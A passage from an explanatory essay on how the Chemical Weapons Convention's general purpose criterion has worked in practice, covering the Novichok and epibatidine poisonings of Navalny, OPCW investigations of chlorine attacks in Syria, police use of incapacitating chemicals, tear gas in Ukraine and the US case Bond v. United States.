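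Listing also helps with detection. The OPCW has added data on some of the new chemicals to the reference database its laboratories use to identify samples. An inspector looking for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals at a factory now has a reason to look for Novichok agents and is better equipped to recognise them.

These rules work best for governments that obey them. A state with a secret stockpile already had a duty to declare it before 2020, and adding the chemical to a list does not make that state more likely to do so. The rules also exempt research and medical laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, but an assassin needs far less than 100 grams.

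States also did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. According to former Soviet scientists, the first Novichok agents came from a research institute at Shikhany in Russia. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the site. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules if it was demolished before the amendment took effect.

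### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2020

Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that the new entries still had gaps. One entry, from Russia's proposal, named a single chemical and left out its close relatives. Another family of chemicals that Mirzayanov had described was missing. They feared that a state could develop variants outside the list.

On 20 August 2020, about ten weeks after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia. Two days later he was on his way to a hospital in Germany, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Confirms Nerve Agent Used in Navalny Poisoning*. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a nerve agent from the Novichok group. Germany then asked the OPCW for technical assistance, and the OPCW's analysis confirmed that the poison was a nerve agent similar to several chemicals states had just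 listed, though it was not on the list itself.

The case shows how soon a list can become outdated, even when it has just been updated and includes billions of variants. It does not show that the poisoners chose the agent because it was unlisted. They may have used what they had, and choosing an unlisted agent gave them no legal advantage, since using any nerve agent to kill someone is illegal.

Kelle concludes from the case that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". He still considers the Schedules useful for verification and doesn't object to adding more chemicals. He worries that governments may treat an updated list as a solution, even though the treaty's protection against new poisons comes from the general purpose criterion.

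Kelle therefore recommended that member states reaffirm the criterion at their review conference in May 2023 and make clear that it applies to more than war between states. The treaty's negotiators in the 1980s were thinking mainly about armies, but its text already covers assassination because states promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances". Kelle worried that repeated assassinations might still weaken the wider taboo if other states came to see them as a separate and lesser matter. As a precedent, he cited the working group on terrorism that member states set up in 2001, even though the treaty does not mention terrorists. The 2023 conference ended without an agreed final document.

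States found it harder to respond to the 2020 poisoning than to classify it. Russia proposed that the OPCW send it a technical team, and the Director-General said several times that one was ready, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states asked Russia four questions under Article IX of the treaty, which lets members ask each other about possible breaches. Russia quickly sent a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgment, did not answer the questions. That November, 55 states repeated the request. They did not ask for a challenge inspection, and Kelle doubted that one would have produced more than circumstantial evidence about who was responsible.

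### The epibatidine allegation

Navalny returned to Russia in 2021, and the authorities imprisoned him. He died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes.

Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of poisoning Navalny with epibatidine. Their statement, published by the German Federal Foreign Office as *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026), makes three claims with different degrees of certainty. It says that analyses of samples from Navalny "conclusively confirmed" epibatidine. It calls poisoning "highly likely" to be the cause of death, given the toxin's strength and the reported symptoms. It infers that Russia was responsible from the facts that Navalny died in a Russian prison and that epibatidine does not occur naturally in Russia.

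The *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) adds that national laboratories carried out the analyses. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that the samples were secretly taken out of Russia. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States did not dispute the finding.

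Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected the five governments' accusation. In a speech to the Executive Council (Tarabrin 2026, *Statement by the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the OPCW*), he argued that Russia had no motive to kill a man already in prison, while hostile intelligence services could use him as a martyr. He also said that companies in several Western countries sold epibatidine. In a second speech at the same session, he complained that the five governments had not explained who took the samples or how they reached the laboratories, and had not released the results. He suggested that someone in the West might have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples.

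The complaint about the samples has some merit. In Salisbury, OPCW staff collected their own samples, so outsiders did not have to rely on Britain's account. In this case, they have to trust the five governments and whoever took the samples out of Russia. Tampering still seems much less plausible than poisoning, because it would have required all five governments to take part or someone to deceive all of their laboratories. Commercial sales weaken any claim that only a state could obtain the toxin, but they do little to explain how it entered the body of a closely guarded prisoner. The Czech Republic (2026) told the Council that the toxin's presence had no "plausible benign explanation".

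### Whether the treaty covers a frog toxin

Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'* reported that Russia also made a legal argument, telling the OPCW that it cannot consider the case because epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers epibatidine, even though the substance is on none of the Schedules and is a toxin, the kind of poison that the Biological Weapons Convention names. The Schedules do not define chemical weapons. The treaty's definition of a toxic chemical applies whatever the substance's origin, so it includes epibatidine, which can kill through its chemical action whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory.

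The Director-General gave the same answer in a letter of 2 March 2026, which he described to the Council in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). He added that Schedule 1 already lists two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Those entries would make no sense if the treaty excluded toxins.

The statement also explains how the purpose test applies to epibatidine. Researchers have synthesized it since the 1990s, hoping to develop painkillers, but they gave up on that use because the dose that relieves pain is too close to the dose that harms. A laboratory may lawfully keep a small amount for research, but the same amount is a chemical weapon if its holder intends to kill a prisoner with it. Russia denies the killing and has not claimed that any permitted purpose would excuse it.

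In *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the legal scholar Barry de Vries concludes that both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention apply. The biological convention covers synthetic epibatidine as well as the natural toxin. It does not expressly mention use, but states have long understood it to prohibit using toxins as well as possessing them. The two treaties were meant to overlap, since under Article XIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, nothing in that treaty limits a state's duties under the biological one.

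Russia's argument is therefore wrong on the text, and neither the Director-General nor de Vries treats it as a close question. But accepting it would have had a large practical effect. Under the biological treaty, the five governments could have asked Russia for voluntary consultations or complained to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. De Vries thinks they chose the OPCW because it has inspectors and procedures for investigating a breach. The full conference of its member states can also restrict a non-compliant state's rights and, in extreme cases, recommend collective measures against it.

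A longer list would have made little difference to the legal question. It might have helped with detection, since the Schedules include few toxins and states need not routinely declare small amounts of the others. But a state planning to poison someone would be unlikely to declare the toxin.

### The OPCW's response

On 5 March 2026 the five governments asked the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from Russia. This was a stronger form of the Article IX procedure than the one used in 2021, when states put their questions to Russia directly. The Council forwarded the request the same day. Tarabrin called the request an abuse of the treaty because, in his view, the governments were making an accusation rather than seeking clarification. His objection is weak because the procedure expressly covers concerns about possible non-compliance.

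The Council discussed the case at its meeting of 10 to 13 March, which Russia attended as an observer. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records statements from Russia, its accusers and several other states, including China and Iran. The Council reached no finding about the poisoning and decided to keep the case on its agenda ("remain seized of the matter"). It circulated Russia's formal reply on 13 March. On 4 May, France wrote to the Council about the request and the reply, and the chairperson circulated the letter as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

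Under Article IX, a state that finds an answer inadequate can ask the Council to seek more information, and the Council can have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the evidence. If that fails, the state can request a special session of the Council. It can also request a challenge inspection at any stage. An inspection two years after a death would have obvious limits, but inspectors could visit both the prison and laboratories suspected of making the toxin.

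FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours a tougher policy towards Russia, proposed as a simpler first step that the five governments request a Technical Assistance Visit and let the OPCW check their findings, as Britain did in 2018 and Germany in 2020. The OPCW's check would address some of Russia's complaints about secret results, but it could not establish what had happened to the samples before they reached Western Europe.

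The OPCW also has limited authority to assign blame. It has a team that identifies the users of chemical weapons, but only in Syria. The Director-General told the Council in March that member states would have to decide whether to create a similar arrangement for any other country.

The clearest penalties have come from outside the OPCW. On 3 July 2026 the European Union sanctioned six Russians whom it linked to the development of chemical weapons, including epibatidine. The Centre for Journalist Investigations' *EU imposes sanctions on six Russians involved in Navalny's death* (2026) describes them as scientists and military researchers. Britain sanctioned two Russian research staff over work on epibatidine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. Governments can impose such penalties on their own evidence, without waiting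 for the OPCW to decide whether Russia broke the treaty.

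## Chlorine in Syria: proving purpose and enforcing the ban

Syria is the only country where the OPCW has a team to identify the users of chemical weapons, and that team has mostly dealt with chlorine. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and factories use it to make plastics and medicines. It is not on any of the Schedules, and the reporting rules for unlisted chemicals don't cover it either, because they apply only to carbon compounds. A waterworks can lawfully keep a cylinder of chlorine, but the same cylinder is a chemical weapon if its holder means to gas people with it.

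Possessing epibatidine or a Novichok agent is suspicious because these chemicals have almost no ordinary use. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, so investigators in Syria had to find other evidence of purpose.

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Bashar al-Assad's government declared a stockpile, which other states helped to remove and destroy. In spring 2014, before the removal was complete, people in opposition-held towns began to report that helicopters were dropping chlorine on them.

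### Who could name the culprit

The OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone in Syria was using toxic chemicals as weapons. It could interview victims, collect samples and identify the chemical, but it had no authority to say who was responsible. This restriction was awkward in chlorine cases, because finding that someone used chlorine as a weapon means concluding that their purpose was to cause harm, yet the mission could not identify them.

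In 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly with the OPCW, to identify those responsible for the chemical attacks. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the armed group Islamic State for two attacks with sulfur mustard. Russia, Syria's ally, criticised the mechanism's methods and vetoed the renewal of its mandate in the Security Council. It closed in November 2017.

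Other governments then took the task to the OPCW's full conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team started this work a year later. It investigates attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission considers certain or likely and that the joint mechanism did not resolve.

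| Body | Active | Could name the culprit | Chlorine attacks attributed to Syria | Sarin attacks attributed to Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission | Since 2014 | No | None | None |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015–2017 | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Investigation and Identification Team, first three reports | 2019–January 2023 | Yes | 3 | 2 |

The team's first report covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the chlorine attack targeted the town's hospital. The second and third reports covered chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. These counts are a minimum because they include only attacks that investigators traced to a named culprit.

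### The evidence from Douma

On the evening of 7 April 2018, two yellow cylinders hit apartment buildings in Douma, an opposition-held city that government forces had besieged for five years. One ruptured on a roof and released its chlorine rapidly, killing 43 people whom investigators could name. The other broke through the roof of an empty building and leaked slowly. OPCW (2023) reported these findings almost five years later, after investigators reviewed 66 witness statements, 70 samples and more than 19,000 files.

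The Fact-Finding Mission had collected its samples 14 to 18 days after the attack. By then the gas had gone, so analysts looked for the compounds it leaves behind in materials such as wood. The most heavily chlorinated compounds were close to the cylinder on the roof, and the traces weakened towards the street. Wood from both buildings contained the same chemical traces. A toxicologist and two independent models of how the gas spread supported the survivors' accounts of how quickly people fell ill.

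This proves that chlorine escaped, but a leak from an industrial cylinder could also have killed people. The best evidence of purpose was that someone had fitted each cylinder with a metal frame, tail fins and wheels, which water treatment doesn't require. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the cylinders "were intended to be used as air-delivered munitions". The alteration was evidence of purpose, as it is for articles "made or adapted" for causing injury under English law. The damage to the cylinders and roofs also matched a fall from more than 100 metres.

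To identify the attacker, the team compared witness statements with flight observations and satellite images. At least five helicopters circled over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Five had taken off from Dumayr, the only airbase within range that observers saw active at the time. Syria and Russia controlled the airspace, and both flew that type of helicopter. The team had no conclusive information that anyone other than Syria had flown these five, and it had already found that Syrian helicopters dropped similar cylinders on Ltamenah and Saraqib. This evidence is a reasonable basis for blaming Syria, though it is less direct than the evidence for the gas.

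The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" to believe a conclusion, based on sufficient and reliable information. Other international fact-finding bodies use the same standard, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. The team cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state broke the treaty.

The standard still excluded what would have been the most direct proof of intention. At least two sources told the team that Syrian officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine that evening and that a particular general had asked for it, but the team could not corroborate this and did not rely on it. The team also left open who gave the order and whether one helicopter or two carried the cylinders.

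### Objections from Syria and Russia

Both governments denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, and argued that doing so would have served no military or political purpose. They said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support. In some versions of this account, those who staged it placed the cylinders by hand, spread household bleach and brought in the bodies of people who had died elsewhere.

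The team investigated these possibilities and found no evidence for them. Each cylinder with its frame weighed almost 300 kilograms, so anyone staging the scene would have had to carry two of them up narrow stairs during heavy shelling without being noticed. They would also have had to imitate the pattern of chemical traces without knowing where inspectors would take samples, and before some of the research on what chlorine does to wood existed. The condition of the bodies in verified footage showed that the victims had died no more than about 16 hours earlier, and none had visible wounds. Russia did not dispute that the cylinders might have contained chlorine.

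Russia also argued that Syrian helicopters never fly below 2,000 metres over towns, but the team had concluded that the helicopter was below 1,000. The team replied that the attack took place after sunset, when flying low was less risky, and that neither government had supplied the flight records the team requested.

A more difficult objection came from inside the OPCW, in a dissenting inspector's engineering assessment that leaked in 2019. The inspector could not explain how the second cylinder had ended up on a bed when the hole in the ceiling was not directly above it. The team's expert suggested that the cylinder lost most of its speed in the roof, hit the floor and bounced. This shows only that the cylinder could have reached the bed that way. But that cylinder killed nobody, and the chemical evidence does not depend on its exact path.

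The Fact-Finding Mission had also reported signs of tampering at the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. These signs are a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the position of objects, but they do not particularly support the theory that the attack was staged, because government forces had taken the city before the inspectors arrived.

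Russia argued that the conference had no legal power to create the team, so states had no duty to help it. The conference relied on Article VIII, which makes it responsible for overseeing the treaty and reviewing compliance. The treaty mentions no such team, but reviewing compliance would be difficult without asking who had used a weapon.

Syria refused to let the team visit Douma. It had told the OPCW in 2018 that it was storing the two cylinders securely for its own investigation, but in 2021 it reported that they had been destroyed. It never shared any results from that investigation. Unlike someone caught carrying a knife in England, Syria did not have to prove an innocent purpose, and the investigators had to make their case without its help.

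### The penalties

In July 2020, after the report on Ltamenah, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare its remaining chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria met none of these demands. The decision, which OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reproduces, named sarin without qualification but required Syria to declare chlorine only if it was "not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention", meaning chlorine not intended for a permitted use. This applies the general purpose criterion correctly, but Syria could have answered that all its chlorine was for drinking water, and inspectors could not have disproved that by counting cylinders.

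In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Oman Observer. Newsday reports that no member state had been penalized this way before. Syria remained a member with all its duties, and L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the loss of rights "largely symbolic".

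Individual governments acted faster than the OPCW. The United States imposed financial sanctions on 271 employees of Syria's main weapons research centre in April 2017, less than three weeks after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. The United States, Britain and France launched air strikes on Syria on 14 April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma and a week before the inspectors took their first samples there. The OPCW's penalty rested on stronger evidence, but it came four years after the attacks on Ltamenah and did Syria little harm.

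Member states can also penalise a government without finding that it broke the treaty, by declining to elect it to the Executive Council. On 24 November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Voters may have been thinking of the invasion of Ukraine, reports that Russian troops use tear gas there, or the Novichok poisonings, so the result can't be read as a judgment on any single case. Russia can still vote in the full conference, but not when the Council decides how to handle an accusation.

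### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to open sites and archives to the OPCW. Syria had originally declared 26 locations. The OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been connected to the weapons programme, and by May 2026 its staff had visited more than 20.

That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). At the UN Security Council, Britain called the findings further proof that Assad had deceived other countries. Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

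The inspectors had long suspected that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Since 2014 they had raised 26 problems with it and settled only seven. But they could not find the missing weapons until a government wanted them to. Even a cooperative government may lack full control of its sites. In January 2026 OPCW staff visited locations around Aleppo, and the Syrian army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from one of them.

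Syria corrected its declaration on 15 June 2026. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although 19 of the 26 problems remained open. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure first, but the conference had made an exception in November 2025. The exception seems sensible, since the suspension would otherwise have penalised the new government for the old one's secrecy. Abdulghany stresses that the July decision does not certify the new declaration as complete or protect anyone from prosecution.

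Syria has begun destroying Assad-era chemical weapons. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that it eliminated at least 42 aerial bombs and calls this the first such effort since 2014. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), written for the state news agency, reports that Syria announced in late November that it had destroyed a first chemical missile while the OPCW verified the work. Syria is also preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the chemical weapons programme, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

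A lack of money may now limit the OPCW's work in Syria more than a lack of access does. The Director-General estimated that this work would need about €12.3 million in additional funds for 2027. But in October 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warned that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

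Any member state could have requested a challenge inspection in Syria from October 2013 onwards, but none did.

Several reasons seem likely. The accuser must say what it suspects and where, which may reveal its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared, and the Executive Council may consider whether the accuser abused the procedure and should pay some of the costs. The accused state can also keep inspectors outside the requested site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Inspectors may watch the exits during that time, but staff at a small laboratory could still destroy evidence. In a chlorine case, inspectors might find only cylinders that could belong to a waterworks.

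States also had other ways to investigate Syria. A 2013 Security Council resolution already required it to give OPCW staff "immediate and unfettered access" to any site they considered important. Syria ignored this requirement when the team asked to visit Douma, and there is little reason to think it would have treated a challenge inspection differently. No state has requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years, so the first request would probably seem unusually hostile, which gives governments another reason to avoid making one.

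### How much the criterion achieved

The general purpose criterion covered chlorine. Syria and Russia disputed who had attacked Douma, but neither argued that the treaty allows gassing people with an unlisted chemical. If the treaty had banned only the chemicals on its Schedules, Syria could have surrendered its sarin and lawfully stockpiled chlorine bombs.

Detection worked much better after an attack than before one. Victims, craters and altered cylinders gave investigators evidence of purpose that a store of ordinary cylinders could not have provided. The OPCW recognised that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it learned where the weapons were only after a change of government.

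The consequences were too slow and too mild to stop the attacks. In 2016, the joint mechanism first blamed the Syrian government for using chlorine, and the attacks on Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma all came later. The investigations may still matter in court, because the OPCW has preserved its evidence for prosecutors and some of the suspects are no longer under Assad's protection.

The treaty's clearest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that member states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared by then, about 72,000 tonnes. That figure covers only what governments chose to declare. More weapons have since been found in Syria, though not enough to change the total much.

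The criterion probably deserves little direct credit for the destruction of the 72,000 tonnes. Most of it consisted of well-known agents such as sarin, VX and mustard, which a simple list would have banned just as well. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest stockpiles, had also agreed to destroy most of them in 1990, before the treaty existed. Much of the remaining credit belongs to declarations, inspectors and a great deal of money. The criterion contributed by making it illegal to replace the old weapons with unlisted ones, such as the Novichok agents, but nobody can measure how many new weapons governments decided not to build for that reason.

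## Police use of chemicals and Bond v. United States

In Syria, investigators had to work out who had used chlorine and why. In other cases the facts are fairly clear, and the dispute is about what the permitted purposes include. Russia interpreted law enforcement, a permitted purpose, broadly enough to cover an aerosol that killed well over 100 hostages in a Moscow theatre. American prosecutors applied the ban on chemical weapons to a woman who gave a rival a minor burn on the thumb.

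### What police may use

The treaty permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Without this exemption, police tear gas would be a chemical weapon, because it temporarily incapacitates people and police use it for that effect.

Tear gas is a riot control agent, which the treaty defines as a chemical not listed in any of the Schedules that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Governments must tell the OPCW which of these agents they hold. Article I separately forbids using them "as a method of warfare". Police may therefore fire tear gas at rioters, but soldiers may not fire it into an enemy trench.

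Police may use tear gas on civilians, but armies may not use it against enemy soldiers. One reason is that soldiers under attack cannot easily tell tear gas from a nerve agent, and they might respond with something worse. Another is that armies can use tear gas to drive people out of shelter and then shoot them, as American forces did in Vietnam.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not make clear whether police may use toxic chemicals other than riot control agents. It permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which suggests that law enforcement is broader than riot control, and governments that execute prisoners by lethal injection presumably rely on that reading. But if police may use anything outside Schedule 1, a government could develop powerful sedatives, fill munitions with them and claim they are for police use. The convention's limit on types and quantities might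 do little to prevent this, since a country with a large police force could justify a large stock.

### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and threatened to blow it up. After more than two days, Russian security forces released an aerosol through the ventilation system and stormed the building. The militants died, and so did about 130 hostages, nearly all of them from the chemical and poor medical care afterwards. Russian officials said the aerosol contained a derivative of fentanyl, a strong opioid that anaesthetists use.

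The security forces were trying to free the hostages, which is law enforcement on any ordinary reading. The chemical was much less clearly a type suited to that purpose, since about 15% of the hostages died. Russia could reply that the militants might have killed everyone. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the rescue and medical care badly, but not by deciding to use the chemical. The court applied human rights law and did not decide what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

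OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) quotes a finding by the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board that such chemicals "can have a very low safety margin when delivered as an ...". An anaesthetist can adjust the dose for each patient and help the patient breathe, but an aerosol spreads unevenly through a building, and the people inside vary in how strongly they react. The aerosol also has to work before an armed person can respond, so a dose that reliably stops a healthy militant may kill a weaker hostage.

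### The 2021 decision

Governments argued about these chemicals for years after the siege. More than 40 states, including the United States and Britain, issued a joint paper, OPCW's *Aerosolisation of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2018). Russia answered that the treaty does not regulate police use of such aerosols.

By 2020 Russia was asking for a longer process. It proposed that states clarify the rules on riot control agents, agree on definitions of terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and "temporary disabling effect", and then formally amend the treaty (quoted in slides by the British arms control scholar Dando, 2020). The request for definitions was reasonable, because many medicines act on the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). But a single state can block an amendment, so this process would have given Russia a veto.

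The Executive Council deferred the draft decision in March 2020 and recommended it a year later. Speaking for Switzerland, Walker-Nederkoorn (2021) said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* that more than 50 states had submitted the draft to the full conference. The conference adopted it on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, with France in favour and Russia against. The French delegation said in *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic* (2021) that states should deal with the issue within the Chemical Weapons Convention, the opposite of Russia's position in 2018.

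Under the decision, aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision defines these chemicals by their effect and method of delivery instead of listing them, so it also covers sedatives that nobody has invented yet. States presented it as an interpretation of the existing ban, so they did not need an amendment. According to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* (2021), the US State Department said the decision would stop countries from hiding offensive weapons work "under the guise" of law enforcement.

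| Chemical | Police use at home | Use as a method of warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Tear gas and other riot control agents | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Aerosol that acts on the central nervous system | Unlawful, under the 2021 decision | Unlawful |
| The same chemical in a dart or injection | Not settled by the 2021 decision | Unlawful |
| Nerve agent on Schedule 1 | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The decision does not affect other permitted purposes, so hospitals can still use anaesthetic gases. It also does not define "central nervous system-acting", create new inspections or settle whether a government may keep these chemicals for police to use in some other form. It notes that munitions designed to harm people through the toxicity of such aerosols are chemical weapons. Because the decision rests on the current state of science, the conference asked the Scientific Advisory Board to keep reviewing the subject.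 A government that claimed to have a safer aerosol could therefore ask the conference to reconsider.

It is also unclear how much the decision constrains the states that voted against it. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* warns that they "may not feel constrained". A large majority's reading carries weight in any later dispute about the treaty's meaning, but Russia can say it never accepted that reading.

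### Tear gas in Ukraine

The rule against using tear gas in war is clearer than the police exemption, yet the OPCW has repeatedly found tear gas on the front line in Ukraine. OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a trench. In February, OPCW (2025) reported CS in more grenades and in the soil and vegetation where they had lain.

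The third case, from February 2025, has the most detailed evidence. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), a Ukrainian border guard near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video feed of an approaching drone and saw that it was heading for his position. His commander shot at it from about 30 metres. The drone hit the ground and burned, and the men who put out the fire saw two grenades with the wreckage. Laboratories found CS in the grenades and very low levels of it on the drone's frame.

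The purpose is easier to judge in Ukraine than in Moscow or Syria, because there were no riots to control in the trenches. But the OPCW did not identify who used the chemicals in these cases. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that OPCW staff said their mandate did not cover where the grenades came from.

Ukraine then investigated a September 2024 attack itself, with OPCW help, and sent its report to all member states in November 2026. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first investigation to link the CS to the Russian military. The evidence includes a video, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026) reports that Russia's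 envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication.

The OPCW's laboratories confirmed CS in samples from the scene, and its staff found that Ukraine's methods met the organisation's standards. This makes tampering less likely, but it is not an OPCW finding that Russia was responsible. Ukraine says there have been about 14,000 such incidents, 3,000 of which left troops needing medical attention. The OPCW has examined only a handful, so the total depends on Ukraine's records. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so, which Ukraine denies.

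If Russian troops did use CS this way, it was probably to force soldiers out of trenches and then fire on them, the tactic that justified the rule. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) cites Western intelligence findings that they used it for this purpose. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking gas from the First World War, an accusation Russia denies. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so it cannot count as a riot control agent even when police use it.

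On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents as weapons, and for the perpetrators to be identified "through the mechanisms of the OPCW" (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). The OPCW's team for identifying perpetrators still covers only Syria. Ukrainian investigators have named a Russian colonel as a criminal suspect for allegedly ordering attacks with CS grenades.

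### A poisoning in Pennsylvania

In 1998, the United States applied the treaty's ban to individuals with a law that closely follows the treaty's definition. The law makes it a federal crime to possess or use a toxic chemical for any purpose that is not permitted. A court can impose any number of years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the victim dies.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned in 2006 that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over the next months, Bond went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. She had stolen one from her employer and bought the other online. Both can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that Bond wanted only to cause a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and the friend avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed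 it with water.

The local police took no action, but postal inspectors put cameras around the house and filmed Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with violating the chemical weapons law and stealing mail. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, as the Congressional Research Service (2014) explains, and received a six-year sentence, according to The New York Times.

In June 2014, all nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse the judgment against Bond, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them in *Bond v. United States* that the federal chemical weapons law did not cover what she had done. American states normally prosecute local crimes such as assault, and Roberts would not assume that Congress meant to take over that work unless it clearly said so.

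He found no clear statement in the broad definition, for several reasons. An ordinary English speaker would not call Bond's powders a chemical weapon. The law came from a treaty about warfare and terrorism. Pennsylvania already had laws against assault, reckless endangerment and harassment that probably covered her conduct. Under the government's reading, a parent who thought about poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

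The goldfish example is a fair criticism of the text, which covers harm to animals and has no minimum dose. Roberts's claim that the government's reading would cover the detergent under the kitchen sink is less fair, because the purpose test excludes detergent unless its holder means to hurt someone or something with it.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the law's wording clearly made Bond's chemicals chemical weapons, because they could cause death or injury and she did not have them for a permitted purpose. When a law defines a term, he argued, courts must use that definition even if it differs from ordinary speech. He voted for Bond on constitutional grounds instead, arguing that Congress could not use a treaty to reach such a local crime.

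Scalia's reading of the words is stronger. Marquette Law School's *Bond v. United States*, by a law professor, also finds it persuasive. Dorf on Law's *Why Can't Consequences Create Ambiguity?* (2014) identifies the main disagreement as whether far-reaching consequences can make clear words ambiguous. Roberts' approach is easier to defend as a judgment about what Congress wanted, since it is hard to believe that legislators implementing a disarmament treaty were thinking about chemicals spread on a door knob.

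The ruling did not narrow the treaty. Roberts doubted that the treaty had anything to do with Bond's conduct, but he said the court did not need to interpret it.

### What courts need from a broad definition

A criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids. A very broad definition can do this if its terms are clear. Scalia argued that the law was at least clear before the ruling, and he called it "broad and unintelligible" afterward. Guilt now depends partly on whether the chemical is one that "an ordinary person would associate with instruments of chemical warfare", and partly on the circumstances.

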